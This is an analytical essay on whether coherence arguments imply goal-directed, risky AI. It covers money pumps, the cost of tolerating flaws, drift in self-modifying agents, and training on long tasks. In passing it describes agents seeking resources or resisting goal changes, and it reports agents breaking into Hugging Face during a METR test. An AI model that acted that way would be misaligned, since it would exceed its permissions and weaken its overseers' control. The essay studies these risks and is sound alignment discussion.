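Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever twitch it makes next and 0 to everything else, yet it threatens nobody. So we can't predict what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility unless we also know something about its utility function. Philosophers have added that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that can compare any two prospects. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg. This person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and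 end up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid such losses by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know which trades are coming, this rule never forces them to act against a preference. There is also no known money pump for the Archimedean axiom. The closest argument shows only that some agents who violate it would pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which isn't a sure loss.

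Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function would value this exact sequence of purchases, but if the program's internal preferences are for gym access and money, the program and its makers both have a reason to change its behavior. Competition with less wasteful programs adds pressure. Grace expects a reformed assistant to pursue gym access and money more consistently, which would make it more goal-directed. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of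 thousands of years of evolution haven't made people coherent.

### The cost of tolerating a flaw

Bounded optimality gives a way to estimate how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Suppose an agent has an inconsistency and loses 5 units of utility each time somebody exploits it. The agent can prevent the loss by checking each choice, but every check lowers its utility by 0.001 units.

If somebody exploits the flaw once in 10,000 choices, the agent loses an average of 5/10,000, or 0.0005, per choice by tolerating it. That is half of what it would lose by checking, so it should tolerate the flaw. If somebody exploits the flaw once in 100 choices, the agent loses 0.05 per choice by tolerating it, 50 times what it would lose by checking, so it should check. The two losses are equal at one exploitation in 5,000 choices.

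The agent might also start checking only after it has lost something. The table gives the average total cost of each program over 10,000 choices. The last column is for a designer who thinks there is a 90% chance that exploiters are rare and a 10% chance that they are common.

| Program | One exploitation in 10,000 choices | One in 100 | Designer unsure which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | **5** | 500 | 54.5 |
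| Always checks | 10 | **10** | 10 |
| Starts checking after its first loss | 6.8 | 14.9 | **7.6** |

If the designer is unsure, the best of these programs is one that stays inconsistent until someone exploits it, then becomes consistent. This works only if the agent notices its first loss and can survive it.

A developer can sometimes repair a flaw once, by retraining the agent, instead of having every choice checked. If the repair uses 2,000 units and the flaw loses 0.0005 units per choice, the repair breaks even after four million choices. A popular AI service could make that many choices quickly, so its developer may have good reason to fix even rarely exploited flaws. This supports the claim that capable agents will lose their inconsistencies, at least when a repair doesn't make the agent worse at something else.

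Competition doesn't always remove cyclic preferences. Three company directors can each have consistent preferences among plans X, Y and Z, yet when they vote, majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies under heavy competitive pressure still let their boards vote, presumably because rivals rarely get a chance to exploit these cycles and because voting has other benefits. Consistency also doesn't protect against most forms of exploitation. A fraudster with a convincing lie can cheat a coherent agent, so an agent with limited time may do better to spend it checking facts than checking that its preferences are consistent.

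### Will more computing power remove the flaws?

Faster hardware reduces the loss from checking each choice. If that loss falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the break-even point moves from one exploitation in 5,000 choices to one in 50,000. The flaw exploited once in 10,000 choices, which the agent should have tolerated before, is then worth removing.

But more capable agents may also have more to check. An agent that compares 100 options directly has 161,700 sets of three in which a cycle could occur, and one that compares 1,000 has about 166 million. If a new machine is ten times faster but its agent considers ten times as many options, checking every set takes about 100 times longer. An agent can avoid this work by storing one value for each option, which rules out cycles. That works well when the values are easy to calculate, but the limited agents in the decoy and selective-integration examples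 compared options directly because their estimates of value were unreliable.

The evidence from language models is also mixed. Larger models' answers showed more orderly preferences, but their errors did not reliably become more consistent. We can't assume that more computing power will remove every inconsistency, or that the remaining ones will affect the decisions that matter for safety.

### What an observer could exploit

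In his summary of the argument, Shah noted that an agent may leave an inconsistency in place because fixing it isn't worth the effort. Even then, according to the argument, people less capable than the agent should not be able to find any failure they could exploit, because the agent would have found it too.

This is plausible in some cases. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a difficult mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 40%. They then ask how likely it is that this statement and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a proof, so the agent answers 60%. These answers are inconsistent, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. To avoid all such inconsistencies, the agent would have to think of every helpful lemma in advance, which no limited machine can do.

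A trader who already knew the lemma could profit. The trader would pay the agent 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true, then mention the lemma and charge the agent 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the statement and the lemma are both true. The trader keeps 20 cents whatever happens, because whenever the second bet pays out, so does the first. But this takes mathematical knowledge that the agent lacks, so an observer who knew less mathematics than the agent could rarely do it.

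In the worked example, by contrast, the agent tolerates a flaw because exploiters are rare, but their rarity doesn't make the flaw hard to find. Someone who looked for it could take 5 units repeatedly until the agent began to check. The claim that observers will find nothing to exploit therefore needs the further assumption that the agent finds its flaws first or responds quickly when somebody uses one.

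A human learned to beat the Go program KataGo with a repeatable trick, although KataGo was a much stronger player. Its weights stayed the same from game to game, so it could not learn from its losses. A general-purpose agent that reviewed its own failures would be harder to exploit twice, but we might still be able to exploit it once, even if it were more capable than us.

### Agents that change themselves

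Omohundro's own account of self-improvement comes close to bounded optimality. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website Self-Aware Systems, he wrote that a sufficiently powerful system should "closely approximate the optimal rational behavior for its level of resources." He expected systems to become more rational as they acquired resources. On this reading, a self-improving agent could keep some of its inconsistencies for as long as removing them took too many resources.

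It is less clear that an inconsistent agent would want to become consistent. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. To become consistent, the customer in the money pump would have to give up at least one preference, such as the one for cocoa over tea. The reformed customer might then pay a cent to swap cocoa for tea, which the original customer would consider a worse drink. The change is still worthwhile if it prevents enough losses to traders, but the money pump argument leaves out this drawback.

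An imperfect agent can also make itself worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that choose two things at every step, an action and the policy they will follow at the next step. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ, so that with γ = 0.9, utility one step later counts for 90% as much. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by having the option to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues considered an agent whose choices can fall short of the best expected total by up to ε. They proved that by step *t*, the value it loses from then on through self-modification can be as large as approximately

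$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility that any agent could earn from that point on.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can earn at most 10. The possible loss grows from 0.01 at step 1 to about 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45 and the full 10 at step 67. Viewed from step 1, utility at step 67 counts for less than a thousandth of its full value. An agent whose policy falls only 0.01 short of optimal at the start may therefore lose everything it could have earned from step 67 on.

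The loss doesn't grow in this way if the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the loss is never more than 0.2. Such an agent judges every change to itself by nearly the right standard and never makes one that looks worse.

These are worst-case results for agents with an unlimited ability to modify themselves and no human to correct them. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly, but their result undermines the assumption that self-modification reliably makes agents more rational. They present this as a danger, because an agent that started with the right goals could drift away from them. Their measure doesn't distinguish between an agent that becomes ineffective and one that competently pursues something else, since either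 change would lower its score.

A boundedly optimal program would not drift in this way if the designer cared about late steps as much as early ones and the machine could run the same program with self-modification switched off. That version would score higher, so the drift would be part of the training gap.

### The best program for the wrong utility function

Russell, who helped define bounded optimality precisely, is also one of the best-known researchers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The two positions are compatible because a program can be boundedly optimal even if its designer gave it the wrong utility function. Russell worries that people rarely manage to specify everything they care about, so a machine that gets better at pursuing a fixed objective can do more harm.

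For example, a delivery company might score its route planner only on travel time, even though it also wants to keep trucks away from a school. Suppose the road past the school is the quickest route for 100 trips a day. A perfectly rational planner would use it for all 100. The best program for a slow phone might miss it on 10 trips because it runs out of time. The standard permits that departure from perfect rationality, but the program would still send 90 trucks past the school. A badly trained program for the same phone might find the road on only 60 trips. Closing the training gap between these two programs would send 30 more trucks past the school, and the remaining departure from perfect rationality would prevent very little harm.

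We shouldn't expect the departures from coherence that bounded optimality permits to reduce risk, because the best program for a given machine has them only when no program without them scores higher on that machine. In the decoy example, reversing a preference led to better choices. If the agent's utility function had been harmful, the reversal would have made the agent more effective at doing harm.

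Inconsistency could still prevent some harm by making long plans fail. If a harmful plan has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the plan less than 8% of the time. But developers can run many copies of an agent, and if 100 copies tried the plan independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The incident suggests that agents can do harm without ideal coherence.

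### Programs without goals

One reason for less concern is that a bounded-optimal program need not represent a goal. The route planner, for example, stores only a table of junctions and turnings. If someone took the phone it runs on to another city, it would give useless directions. It would not look for a new way to save time, because it contains no instruction to save time.

This matters because step 4 is most worrying for agents that find new ways to achieve their goals, such as acquiring resources or preventing people from changing those goals. As Shah pointed out, Omohundro's argument starts from systems that already have goals and try to accomplish them. A stored policy can score highly in its task environment without tending to pursue goals elsewhere.

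However, limited memory can also make a program more goal-directed. A task with 20 decisions in a row and 10 options for each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and a table with one byte per sequence would fill a hundred million terabytes. A program that predicts the results of its actions and picks the ones that lead to a good outcome could be far smaller. For long and varied tasks, the best program that fits on a real machine may therefore do some planning. Training can produce planning that nobody built in, as it did in the chess network that looks ahead within a single pass.

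Bounded optimality gives no general reason to expect programs without goals. Under this standard, goalless programs are more likely when tasks are short and familiar or the machine has very little time to compute, and less likely when a program has to handle many situations that it can't store separately.

### The argument about training on long tasks

In 2026 the dispute over goals resumed in the comments under Shah's post. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that a strategy that runs in circles will do badly in almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes, and that evolution selects against such strategies in animals. In his view, training would remove a preference for running in circles for its own sake, even though one can imagine an agent that has it. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as a real example.

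Another commenter replied that one can't conclude that a very competent AI would be dangerous without first showing that it cares about outcomes. Shah's point was that coherence alone can't show this. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky had given a separate reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, which is that developers already train them on outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results.

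The discussion then turned to an imaginary stock market game in a school, where the students only want the prices to show funny numbers and don't care about finishing with the most play money. One commenter said that this market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people with more coherent strategies.

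The answer is right about the market, because students who lose their money also lose their influence over prices. Training affects a model's preferences in the same way only if those preferences affect its score. A model that repeatedly rewrites a file and then undoes the change will lose reward on a long software project, but cyclic preferences about drinks won't affect its reward there, so the training won't push it to make them consistent. Long-horizon reinforcement learning should therefore make models more consistent in pursuing the results that developers score, but it may leave other inconsistencies in place.

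Shah had already moved some way towards this view. In an earlier comment, he wrote that deep reinforcement learning seemed more likely to produce general AI than he had thought when he wrote the post, so he expected powerful AI systems to be more goal-directed. He still thought it was unclear whether such training leads to goal-directed systems.

### Which version survives

The argument from coherence to risk fails when it infers ideal coherence from capability alone. A capable agent can keep an inconsistency if removing it would take more resources than it saves, and an agent that tries to improve itself may not succeed. Even an agent without exploitable inconsistencies might have a harmless utility function or no recognizable goal.

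A more modest version of the argument still holds without assuming ideal coherence. Developers train AI systems on long tasks and score them by results. On a large machine, the best program for such tasks is likely to steer towards high-scoring results in many situations, and better training brings a system closer to that program. If those results differ from what people want, the better-trained system can do more harm.

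Each part of this version of the argument depends on assumptions that could prove false. For example, developers could score how a system works as well as its results, or the best programs could be narrower than expected. But leftover inconsistency is a poor safeguard, because training pushes hardest against the inconsistencies that most reduce a system's reward.
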